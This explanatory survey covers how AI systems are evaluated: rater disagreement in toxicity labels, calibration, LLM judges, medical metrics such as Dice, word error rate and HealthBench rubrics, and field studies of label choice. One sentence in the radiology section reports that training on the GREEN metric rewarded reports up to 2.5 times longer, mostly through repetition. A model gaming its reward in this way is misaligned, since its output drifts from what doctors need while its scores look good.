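Gordon and colleagues wanted a metric to estimate what proportion of people agree with a model's decisions. Comparing the model with every recorded answer would be too harsh, because some answers are slips. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, raters were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Gordon and colleagues therefore try to recover each rater's *primary label*, the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers.

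They begin by estimating how often raters contradict themselves. Many datasets contain the same question twice, as a check on attention. For a yes-or-no question, let $r$ be the share of repeated questions on which a rater gave two different answers, and let $p_{\text{flip}}$ be the probability that any one answer is not the rater's primary label. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so

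$$r = 2\,p_{\text{flip}}(1 - p_{\text{flip}}), \qquad p_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}.$$

If raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions, $p_{\text{flip}}$ is 10%. Raters contradict themselves less often on clear cases, so Gordon and colleagues group items by how divided the raters were and make a separate estimate for each group. For datasets without repeated questions, they use patterns across raters to predict each person's answers, and take the error rate of those predictions as $p_{\text{flip}}$.

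The next step removes the estimated slips. If $p$ is the share of raters who gave a particular answer, the estimated share who hold it as their primary label is

$$p^* = \frac{p - p_{\text{flip}}}{1 - 2\,p_{\text{flip}}},$$

with anything below zero counted as zero. The formula works on the group as a whole and doesn't identify which rater slipped. Finally, they draw at least ten answers per item from the corrected shares and calculate any ordinary metric, treating each drawn answer as a correct one.

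Suppose five raters judge each of five comments, and $p_{\text{flip}}$ is 10% throughout.

| Raters who answered "toxic" | Gold label | Estimated share whose stable answer is "toxic" | Estimated share who agree with the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Toxic | 100% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | Toxic | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 of 5 | Toxic | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 of 5 | Not toxic | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0 of 5 | Not toxic | 0% | 100% |

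A model that matches all five gold labels has an accuracy of 100% by the usual method. Its accuracy is 87.5% against the raters' estimated stable answers and 84% against their raw answers. No model that has to answer yes or no could do better on these comments, because giving the minority's answer lowers the score.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to five real datasets. They scored a hypothetical model that always predicts the majority answer and so would get a perfect score on an ordinary test.

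| Task | Metric | Against raw answers | Against estimated stable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | AUROC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The toxicity data came from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and covered 1.8 million comments, each rated by four to ten people. The best published model had an AUROC of 0.95 against the gold labels, while the hypothetical perfect model reached 0.73 against the raters. Gordon and colleagues also tested a real model, built to a design popular in Jigsaw's public contest. When they scored it against the raters instead of the gold labels, its AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 and its recall from 0.827 to 0.499.

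The perfect model's recall was also low, at 0.494. The model flags exactly the comments that a majority called toxic, so just over half of the stable "toxic" answers must have come from people who were outvoted, and the gold labels don't reflect those answers.

The 0.73 ceiling applies only to models that answer yes or no. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who object to them could get a higher AUROC, although a platform would still have to decide which ones to remove. Object recognition and word meanings lose much less than toxicity or credibility, but even on photographs, raters disagreed with the majority about 9% of the time, compared with about 20% for adult content. The credibility figure is the least certain because it comes from 50 articles, with no repeated questions.

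Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 577 Jigsaw comments that some raters had judged at least three times, treating each rater's most frequent answer as their true one. The correction brought accuracy 27% closer to its ideal value and AUROC 36% closer, but much of the noise may remain.

### Overconfidence in divided cases

Majority votes also distort calibration. Suppose 70 of 100 people read a sentence one way and 30 another. The gold label is the first reading, so a model that gives it a probability of 70% appears too cautious, and the usual correction raises that probability towards 100%.

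*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo et al., 2026) demonstrated this with artificial data in which one cluster of cases had a 70–30 split. A standard correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points when accuracy was measured against majority votes, but increased it from 6.3 to 9.6 points when accuracy was measured against individual raters' answers. A developer with only the majority votes would have concluded that the correction worked.

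The remedy is to fit the correction to the raters' individual answers. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen answer per item worked as well as the full set, so this need not require more answers than a majority vote. Their best method, which used the full set, cut the error by 55–87% compared with the standard correction. Two of their four datasets contained real disagreements, one about small photographs and the other about whether one sentence follows from another. The other two contained images of skin lesions with simulated disagreements between doctors, so they are weaker evidence about medicine.

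### Choosing a language model as a judge

Developers often use one large language model to rate the output of another, because human ratings are slow and expensive. To check such a judge, they ask people to rate a sample of outputs, turn the ratings into gold labels, and measure how often the judge agrees with them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method can favour the wrong judge when an item has more than one reasonable rating, which it calls *rating indeterminacy*.

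The instructions for most rating tasks use *forced choice*, which means a rater must pick one answer even if she finds "toxic" and "not toxic" equally defensible. The alternative is to let her mark every answer she considers reasonable, which gives a *response set*.

Suppose a company has 100 chatbot answers. People find 60 plainly harmless and 10 plainly toxic, and think the other 30 could reasonably count as either. When they have to choose, they mark those 30 "not toxic". Judge A also accepts either label for the 30, but marks them "toxic" when it has to choose. Judge B rates all 30 as plainly harmless. On forced choices, judge A agrees with people on 70 answers and judge B on all 100, so the company picks judge B. But judge A is the better choice if the company wants to block anything that could reasonably count as toxic. Judge A's response sets, which list every label it accepts for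 an answer, would have identified all 40 such answers, and judge B's only 10.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, evaluates judges for two uses: deciding which outputs to block, and estimating how common a property such as toxicity is. When the task was to judge whether summaries were fluent, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Both models are now old, so newer judges may differ less, or differ in other ways.

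The judge models also settled doubtful cases differently. When a model answered "not fluent", the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53% across models.

The study's main weakness is that nobody had collected response sets from people. Existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets under a range of assumptions based on the judges' behaviour. The best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets until the researchers assumed that 20–30% of people who gave a negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. How much the usual method matters in practice therefore depends on this percentage, which still has to be measured in people.

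The first recommendation is to tell raters how to handle doubtful cases, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and defining when to use it. Expert-written rubrics can serve the same purpose. If that is impossible, raters can mark every reasonable answer, though this takes more thought and so costs more. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

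### Disagreement as information

Researchers who favour *perspectivism* want to keep disagreement among raters at every stage of development. They would publish each rater's answers and train models to predict those answers, or at least their distribution, instead of a single gold label.

Xu and Jurgens base their case partly on evidence that people disagree for reasons that matter. They cite research in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academics, and other work that linked raters' political and racial attitudes to whether they found African American English toxic. If most raters don't know a dialect, a majority vote may record their misunderstanding as the correct answer and the better-informed answers as errors.

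A typical perspectivist model has a shared part that processes the text and a smaller part that represents each rater's habits. It can then estimate how a particular rater would judge a comment they have never seen. One system, Jury Learning, uses such estimates to let a developer choose the members of a jury and predict their votes. The developer still has to decide who is on the jury, but that decision is visible.

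Models that predict individual raters' answers tend to be less accurate for raters who disagree more with others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets. For each rater, they compared how often other raters had answered the same items differently with how accurately the algorithms predicted that rater's answers. With ratings scaled from 0 to 1, squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation increase in disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 100, that adds about 250 to the mean squared error.

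The researchers had also expected worse predictions for people who had rated few items, but the number of ratings made no significant difference. Collecting more answers from people with unusual opinions may therefore not be enough to fix the problem, although the study did not test whether predictions improve when the same person rates more items.

This is awkward for perspectivism, because people with unpopular opinions are the ones a majority vote already overrules. Careless rating could explain some of the result, which would be less troubling. A rater who clicks at random will disagree with others and be hard to predict, and researchers can't easily tell him from someone with a considered minority view using the data. Xu and Jurgens raise the same problem for the whole field, since what looks like a difference in perspective may come from confusion or fatigue.

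They also warn against inferring people's opinions from their demographic groups. Gender, race and age are related to ratings on some tasks, such as rating hate speech, but do not consistently explain ratings on others, such as judging whether two words are similar. A model that predicts a woman's answer from the average for women may well misrepresent her.

### The case for one rule

A platform has to leave a comment up or take it down, and its users can reasonably expect it to treat the same words the same way. If moderators each followed their own sense of what is offensive, the outcome would depend on who was on duty.

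*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes two purposes for labels. *Descriptive* annotation encourages raters to give their own opinions, in order to survey what they believe. *Prescriptive* annotation asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. If the guidelines prohibit an insult, a rater who finds it harmless must still label it a violation, and any other label counts as an error. The paper recommends that developers choose one approach deliberately, because labels that record raters' own beliefs are poorly suited to training a model to apply a fixed policy.

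For content moderation, *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) favours prescriptive guidelines. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) says most existing hate speech datasets should use them too, because these datasets are meant for systems that need consistent labels. It finds that many of the datasets instead define hate speech loosely, so their labels unintentionally reflect annotators' opinions.

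The argument also applies to clinics. If a hospital decides that every patient with certain symptoms gets a particular test, a doctor who applies a different threshold is departing from the protocol, even if her reasons are sensible. But many medical questions have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Radiologists may disagree about whether a tumour on a scan is malignant, but a biopsy can usually settle the matter. Their disagreement is still a useful measure of uncertainty.

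If the raters were supposed to be applying a rule, some of the minority answers were mistakes that a good model should overrule. The fall from 0.95 to 0.73 would then reflect badly trained raters or unclear instructions as much as a poor model. The lower score would still estimate how many people would object to the model's decisions, which a platform may want to know even when it is confident in its rule.

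Rules do not remove disagreement. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement. In another, experienced moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts. *Hate Speech Criteria* acknowledges that experts can differ even over criminal law, where the rules are most precise.

In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Mitchell Gordon objects that tighter definitions can lead people to suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. That is a serious flaw in an opinion survey, but in prescriptive annotation raters are supposed to apply the given definition instead of their own views.

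A rule is easier to check if raters record which part of the guidelines they based each label on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotation projects normally lose this information. If projects kept it, a reviewer could tell whether two raters had read a comment differently or applied different clauses, and a platform that changed one clause could find the affected labels.

Somebody also has to write the rule. If a platform forbids all swearing, its model can follow the policy perfectly while most users consider the policy absurd. The platform therefore needs prescriptive labels to measure how well the model follows the rule, and a separate descriptive survey to find out whether users accept it.

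### Who the raters are

Asking people the same question twice shows how stable their answers are, but not whether they understood the question, since someone who misreads a slang word will probably misread it the same way next time. It also doesn't show anything about people who were never asked.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that raters may not represent the people a model affects. Their credibility scores, for example, estimate agreement with 26 workers from the freelancing site Upwork. The analysis left out ratings in the same dataset from 49 students and six experts in science and journalism. Gordon and colleagues also cite research in which feminist activists, antiracism activists and untrained raters all labelled hate speech differently.

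An unrepresentative group of raters can distort the corrected score more than the ordinary score. If 90% of the raters call a comment harmless but only 60% of users would, the gold label is "harmless" for both groups, so the ordinary score is unaffected. But the corrected score would overstate users' agreement with that label by 30 percentage points.

Suppose a comment mocks a small religious minority, and 80% of its members would call the comment toxic, but only 20% of everyone else would. If members make up 2% of the raters, about 21% of all raters will call it toxic. The majority vote will almost certainly be "not toxic", and the deconvolution will correctly estimate that about four-fifths of the raters agree with that label. On a forum where most readers belong to that religion, most readers would call the comment toxic. Hiring more raters from the same pool would only make the 21% estimate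 more precise.

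## Automatic scores for text, images and speech compared with expert judgement

People who rate comments for toxicity choose from a short list of labels. No such list exists for a radiology report, a tumour outline or a consultation transcript, and two good versions will usually differ. Evaluators therefore tend to take one expert's version as the *reference* and measure how closely the software's version resembles it. The reference serves as the label, but a near match gets partial credit. Researchers can ask doctors to rate the same outputs to test whether the versions they prefer get more credit.

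### How resemblance scores work

The simplest scores for text count the words a draft shares with a reference text. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in a draft also occur in the reference, and penalises drafts that are too short. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the draft. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context, so a synonym can earn some credit.

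For speech recognition, the usual measure is the *word error rate*,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, missing and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. For outlines on medical images it is the *Dice coefficient*,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the regions inside the two outlines. If a doctor's outline and the software's each enclose 100 ml of tissue and share 90 ml of it, the Dice coefficient is 0.90. A common rule of thumb, which *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* repeats, is that 0.8 or more means good agreement.

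Suppose a radiologist writes this 20-word report: "There is no pulmonary embolism. The heart is mildly enlarged. There are small effusions on both sides, unchanged since March." A pulmonary embolism is a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. Draft A is identical except that it omits the word "no". Draft B reads: "No pulmonary embolism is seen. Mild cardiomegaly. Small bilateral effusions, stable since March." It means the same as the original, since cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

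All 19 words of draft A occur in the reference. Its word error rate is 1/20, or 5%, and its word overlap, calculated in the same way as Dice, is 2 × 19 / (19 + 20), or 97%. Draft B shares 8 of its 13 words with the reference, so its overlap is 2 × 8 / (13 + 20), or 48%. Draft A's overlap is about twice as high, although it reports a clot the patient doesn't have.

### Correlating a score with expert ratings

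An invented example shows only that such failures are possible. To find out how well a score works in general, researchers calculate it for a set of outputs, have experts rate the same outputs, and correlate the two. Many use Kendall's τ, which considers every possible pair of outputs. If the score and the expert put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then, leaving aside ties,

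$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A Kendall's $\tau$ of 1 means that two orderings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. At 0.40, they agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. Other studies use Pearson's $r$, which measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so an $r$ of 0.5 means that one accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other.

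The correlation between an automatic score and expert judgement depends on which outputs are tested as well as on the score. If the outputs range from excellent to very poor, almost any score will rank them fairly well, but if they are similar in quality, even a good score may show little correlation. Experts also disagree with each other, so a correlation coefficient is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how well two experts' ratings correlate.

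### Radiology reports

In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) took the reports on 100 CT scans of the chest and abdomen and had a language model write three altered versions of each, with between zero and seven deliberate errors. Two radiologists from a group of four independently compared each of the 300 versions with the original. Without knowing which errors were planted, they recorded every error they found and whether it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up.

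The researchers were also testing their own metric, RadMatch. It uses a language model to split both reports into single findings, match them, count the discrepancies and grade how serious each one is. On a scan to look for a clot, it would treat the missing "no" in draft A as a critical error. Its closest rival was the metric from *CRIMSON* (2026), which also uses a language model. The table gives Kendall's τ between each metric and the radiologists' error counts.

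| | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| RadMatch | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| CRIMSON | 0.35 | 0.44 |

CRIMSON came second on significant errors, so no word-overlap score in the comparison did better than 0.35. RadMatch did as well as a second radiologist, but the radiologists agreed rather little about which errors were significant. They agreed much more about which errors existed. The researchers had meant every planted error to be significant, but the radiologists rated as significant only 29% of the errors they recorded.

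Most of the researchers work for Raidium, the company behind RadMatch, and they built both the metric and the test. They do report that asking the same language model for an error count in one step worked about as well as RadMatch on significant errors (0.42) and better on all errors (0.66).

On an older set of 200 chest X-ray reports, RadMatch's coefficient was 0.79, compared with 0.81 between radiologists. The candidate reports in that set came from other patients' records, so they probably varied more in quality and were easier to rank. On 624 model-generated reports, RadMatch's coefficient was 0.52, and those of all earlier metrics were below 0.26.

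*RadEval* (2025), which introduced the set of 624 reports, also ran an analysis that compared reports only with others on the same scan. In that analysis, however, BLEU was among the three best metrics at tracking significant errors, though no metric tracked insignificant ones. Drafts that share more words with the reference therefore tend to contain fewer significant errors, but a doctor can't rely on that tendency when reading a single draft, such as draft A.

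Automatic scores seem to agree better with experts when they weight errors by their consequences. *CRIMSON* compared several ways of scoring 50 cases that six radiologists had annotated, and the correlation with the radiologists' judgement was highest when each error counted in proportion to its severity.

In most of these tests, the radiologists compare one text with another, which is a weakness. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the instructions for GREEN, another metric of this type. They list six kinds of error, including reporting a finding falsely, missing one that is in the reference, and getting a finding's location or severity wrong. If the original radiologist overlooked a tumour and the software found it, the software's finding counts as an error under these rules.

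*RadRef* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, a reference-based metric can't tell whether the software's report is better than the radiologist's. To make that comparison, two radiologists marked false findings and omissions in both reports for each of 100 chest X-rays. RadRef, a metric that needs no reference, agreed with them about which report was better for 63% of the X-rays, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

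A metric can also stop working once developers train models to do well on it. Corbière and colleagues describe a project that used GREEN in training, where it rewarded reports that were up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition. *ReEvalMed* (2025) likewise argues that a high correlation with radiologists' error counts is not enough to show that a metric is reliable in practice.

Counting serious errors can give a very different view of the models. Corbière's team wrote one report describing a normal scan and used it for every patient. In 38 of 41 tests on CT scans, the report-writing models made significantly more serious errors than this template. One model mentioned a hysterectomy in 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate. Some of the other claims counted as errors may be real findings that the radiologist left out. On two of the datasets, though, 43%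 to 69% of the unsupported claims would have to be real findings for even the best-placed model to match the template.

### Outlines of organs and tumours

Before radiotherapy, doctors outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan so that they can aim radiation at the tumour and limit the dose to the organs. In *The illusory correlation between geometrical similarity and physician satisfaction in heart auto‐segmentation*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested two models that outline the heart, using scans of 30 patients with cancer of the left breast. The models had the same design, but one came ready-made and the hospital trained the other on 50 of its own patients. In a blind test, two radiation oncologists from different hospitals and a medical physicist accepted an outline only if they could use it for planning without editing it.

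| | Ready-made model | Hospital-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice coefficient | 0.948 | 0.954 |
| Accepted by first oncologist | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Accepted by second oncologist | 1 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Accepted by physicist | 4 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Both models are excellent by the rule of thumb. The ready-made one tended to make errors at the edges of the heart, particularly the top. Errors there involve little tissue compared with the whole organ, so they hardly change the Dice coefficient, but they may lead doctors to underestimate how much radiation the heart will receive.

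The three raters also judged 17 parts of the heart separately. The strongest correlation between Dice and acceptability for any part was 0.38, 0.41 or 0.48, depending on the rater, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Low correlations are expected when nearly all the Dice coefficients are close to 0.95, and the raters would surely have rejected an outline with a coefficient of 0.3. For two of the raters, the coefficients of accepted outlines were on average only about 0.01 higher than those of rejected ones. Local habits may also explain part of the result, since the hospital-trained model had learned from the hospital's own outlines.

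The opposite can happen with tumours. *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep−learning segmentation model* (Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues, 2026) reports a median Dice coefficient of 0.77 for primary tumours of the head and neck and 0.70 for affected lymph nodes. Both are below the 0.8 threshold, yet two experienced oncologists rated about 80% of the tumour outlines and 73% of the lymph node outlines as usable. Their standard was more lenient than the one in the heart study, because "usable" included outlines that needed some changes. Still, a hospital that knew only the Dice coefficients might reasonably have chosen the wrong software for the heart and rejected useful software for tumours.

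*Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* notes that no Dice threshold is universally accepted for salivary glands. It cites a study in which the average Dice coefficient between experts' outlines of one gland was 0.84. A model can hardly be expected to match one expert more closely than other experts do.

An earlier study, *Are we using appropriate segmentation metrics?* (Kofler, Ezhov and colleagues, 2021), raised doubts about the reference itself. Fifteen radiologists rated outlines of brain tumours from one to six stars without being told who or what had drawn each one. Dice and the other metrics correlated only weakly to moderately with the ratings, and especially weakly for the part of the tumour that matters most in surgery. The reference outlines, which several experts had checked over the years, averaged 4.47 stars, compared with 4.71 for the best single algorithm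 and 4.79 for a combination of seven. An algorithm that drew exactly what the radiologists preferred would therefore have lost marks for departing from the reference.

Automatic scores can also be compared with standards other than expert opinion, such as radiation dose. *Geometrically focused training and evaluation of organs‐at‐risk segmentation via deep learning* measured how much the software's outlines changed the calculated dose to the most exposed two cubic centimetres of organs such as the bladder and rectum. The correlation between Dice and the size of the change was −0.15, so Dice accounted for about 2% of the variation. A weighted version of Dice had a correlation of −0.54 and accounted for about 29% of the variation.

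A hospital that mainly wants to save staff time can measure that instead. In *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation*, Piffer, Buchner and colleagues (2025) timed the work on 20 children's scans and found that correcting the software's outlines took up to 83% less time than drawing outlines by hand.

### Transcripts of consultations

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) collected 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' speech. The transcriptions came from 21 calls in which an automated agent checked on people after cataract surgery, and 21 mock consultations with family doctors. Two clinicians compared each transcription with the correct text and the preceding conversation. They judged whether the mistake would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant.

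 The clinicians gave the same rating in 79% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

Kendall's τ between the word error rate and these ratings was 0.21. The best of the 28 automatic scores, from a model that tests whether one sentence implies another, had a τ with an absolute value of 0.42. In one case, a doctor asked a patient who was short of breath whether her lips were swelling or her throat was closing up. Her answer began "Not throat", but the software transcribed this as "not so". The word error rate was only 12%, but the clinicians considered the impact significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a life-threatening allergic reaction. In another case, "been feeling fine actually" became "it's sitting fine actually", which gave a word error rate of 33% but made no difference to the meaning. All 28 scores were better for the first transcript than for the second.

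The coefficient of 0.21 probably understates how useful the word error rate is for speech in general. The researchers left out perfect transcriptions, which are error-free and harmless, and deliberately included many poor ones, so the average word error rate was about 50%. Impact also had only three levels, which creates many ties and keeps the coefficient below 1 even for an ideal metric. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, which runs the automated calls, and they propose replacing the word error rate with a language model judge. Still, the study does show that among faulty transcriptions, the number of wrong words only weakly predicts which transcriptions would mislead a doctor.

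### Rubrics for health chatbots

A health question can have many good answers that share few words. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, therefore replaces the reference answer with a *rubric*, a list of things an answer should or should not contain. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as getting a fact right or referring an urgent case. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and misleading or harmful content gets negative points. In an invented example, a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 4 for asking when the pain began, and −8 for advice to wait until morning.

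This deals with both problems in the radiology example, because wording no longer matters and a dangerous mistake can lose more points than a trivial one. But somebody has to decide how many points each criterion is worth. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's developers wrote and weighted the criteria without a transparent rationale for ranking one above another or a formal link to medical evidence.

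A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Researchers compare its verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1, which applies the Dice formula separately to the "met" and "not met" verdicts and averages the two results. Random guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. In a sample of 3,000 verdicts, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a different grader on all 29,511 published verdicts and found that it scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672.

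The grader therefore does as well as a physician, but physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even with the criterion in front of them. Scores also depend on the grader. When MeditronFO's researchers graded a model that OpenAI had already tested, their result was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's on one set of criteria and higher on others.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with the same design, had two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, grade the same answers. Agreement varied with the model that wrote the answers. Macro-F1 fell below 0.6 in about 6% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for two others. A small difference between models' scores may therefore be due more to the graders than to the answers.

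Patients, who ask the questions, have no say in HealthBench's criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* explains that "completeness" means including what physicians expect in an answer, such as key steps, caveats and warning signs. Physicians' views also define good communication. A patient might prefer a shorter answer, or one that takes account of what she can afford. Later benchmarks use other sources for their criteria, but not patients. GAPS generates its criteria from clinical guidelines. *EvidenceAgentBench* uses a systematic review as its reference answer, and its author drafted the rubrics, which physicians were still checking.

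### What the raters think they are rating

How much a correlation with human ratings tells us depends on what the raters were asked. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 122 studies of chatbots that help people complete a task, such as customer service systems. The studies measured 108 different constructs, including fluency, helpfulness and trust, but few defined what they were measuring. Those that did sometimes gave incompatible definitions of the same word.

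Researchers also used the same score to measure different qualities. They used BLEU for correctness in some studies, fluency in another and overall quality in yet another. One study assessed users' experience with a questionnaire designed to measure workload. The review's main search ended in December 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so the review can't show whether practice has improved since. It also left out papers that used only BLEU or similar scores, which probably makes the field look more careful than it was.

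Braggaar and colleagues found no automatic measures of trust or of users' overall experience in these studies, so researchers mostly asked the users. The radiology, radiotherapy and speech studies asked only professionals. Their correlations show how well a score can replace a radiologist, an oncologist or a clinician reading a transcript, but patients may care about different errors. The review of 24 studies found that patients with several chronic conditions often have different priorities from their clinicians, so a score that ranks answers exactly as doctors do could still rank them differently from how patients would.

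## Field studies of how organisations choose targets and metrics

The studies of radiology reports, tumour outlines and transcripts compared scores with experts' ratings under conditions that researchers arranged. In an organisation, someone has to choose a label and a metric before anyone can make such a comparison, and they usually have to work with data the organisation already owns. A few researchers have watched people make these choices or interviewed them afterwards.

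### From a good lead to a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a project at an American company given the pseudonym CarCorp. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at CarCorp's parent company and carried out more than 50 interviews. CarCorp collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

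Staff at CarCorp had no settled definition of a good lead. Some thought quality depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They did agree that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they decided to predict which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists had too few past decisions to learn from.

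Credit scores strongly influence dealers, and CarCorp had approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the team switched to predicting credit scores. The scores came from different suppliers as overlapping ranges. One supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. Market research indicated that approval became much more likely above 500, so the business analysts suggested simply predicting whether a person's score was over 500, and this became the label.

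Many people were in the 476–525 range, which could mean either answer. The models' accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin toss. Free tax data by postcode did not help, and the team decided against buying data from a credit agency because it could not tell beforehand whether the data would be useful. Two months later, the company halted the project.

Each step was reasonable, but together they changed what the model would do. Under the original plan, someone with a credit score of 450 could still have reached a dealer who had lent to similar people, whereas under the later plan CarCorp would have treated that person as a bad lead for every dealer. But a model that learned from dealers' past decisions would also have learned their prejudices, while a fixed cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't say which plan is fairer. The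 staff didn't discuss that question and chose on the basis of cost and available data.

By the end, one analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, and no longer to the difficulty of defining a good lead. If the model had worked, CarCorp would have had a high accuracy figure for a question quite different from its original one. A borrower might have asked a third question, such as which dealer would offer an affordable interest rate.

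### Making do with the data at hand

Passi and Barocas chose this case because the work of defining the problem was especially visible in it, but they saw similar changes in other projects. *Measurement as Bricolage*, an interview study of fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, suggests that such changes also happen elsewhere. Guerdan and colleagues asked each data scientist to describe a past project and then choose a label for an imaginary one. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making something out of whatever is available.

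When a label fell short on one of the data scientists' five criteria (validity, simplicity, cost, use in other places and predictive performance), they had several ways to change it. One was *swapping* it for another label, as CarCorp did when it switched from dealers' decisions to credit scores. One interviewee, who wanted to predict health complications from diabetes, began with heart disease but found it hard to predict and swapped it for a measure of kidney function. The new label was closely related to some of the model's inputs, so part of the improvement may have been circular. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but the result would have told a patient worried about a heart attack little.

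*Composing* means combining several outcomes into one label. Another interviewee wanted to measure students' work ethic and had their school grades and their scores on standardised tests. A model predicted each student's grades from the test scores, and the label was the difference:

$$\text{work ethic} = \text{actual grades} - \text{grades predicted from test scores}.$$

A student with a grade average of 2.9 whose test scores predict 3.4 would get −0.5. The interviewee, who taught first-year students, found that those with low values were more willing to copy homework, and that the values also matched who stayed on and graduated. This is evidence of validity, but the difference also reflects anything else that lowers grades without lowering test scores, such as an evening job or a strict teacher.

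Two interviewees used *bridging*, which means predicting an outcome that is easy to measure and checking it against a better one available for only a few people. One worked on an online mathematics course and wanted to know whether rewriting the lessons had helped poor readers, but only a small fraction of schools had shared reading test scores. The team trained a model to estimate reading ability from how students worked through an early lesson, checked it against the scores it had, and then used it for the other students. More testing would have given better data, but the interviewee opposed it because it would have taken time from lessons.

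Others copied a label or metric from earlier projects, or adjusted a definition in small steps. A data scientist working with animal health records revised the definition of a disease 20 to 30 times with a vet, checking each time for misclassified animals. They stopped when about 10% of cases were still wrong.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that this kind of improvisation has merits. Most data scientists can't collect new data, so they can't follow the usual social science advice to define the concept, design a measure and then collect data. Working with real cases can also reveal problems nobody would have foreseen. One interviewee's company built software that marked essays from one to six, and judged it by quadratic weighted kappa, the most common metric for this task. The metric penalises each mark according to the square of its distance from the human marker's. The model with the best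 score almost never gave a six, and students who rewrote an essay dozens of times hoping for a perfect mark did not accept that.

A likely reason is that the metric favours cautious predictions. Suppose a model gives an essay a 40% chance of deserving a six, a 35% chance of a five and a 25% chance of a four. If it answers "six", the average squared distance is 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.35. If it answers "five", the average is 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65, so "five" scores better even though six is the most likely mark. The company changed to a metric that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of a six.

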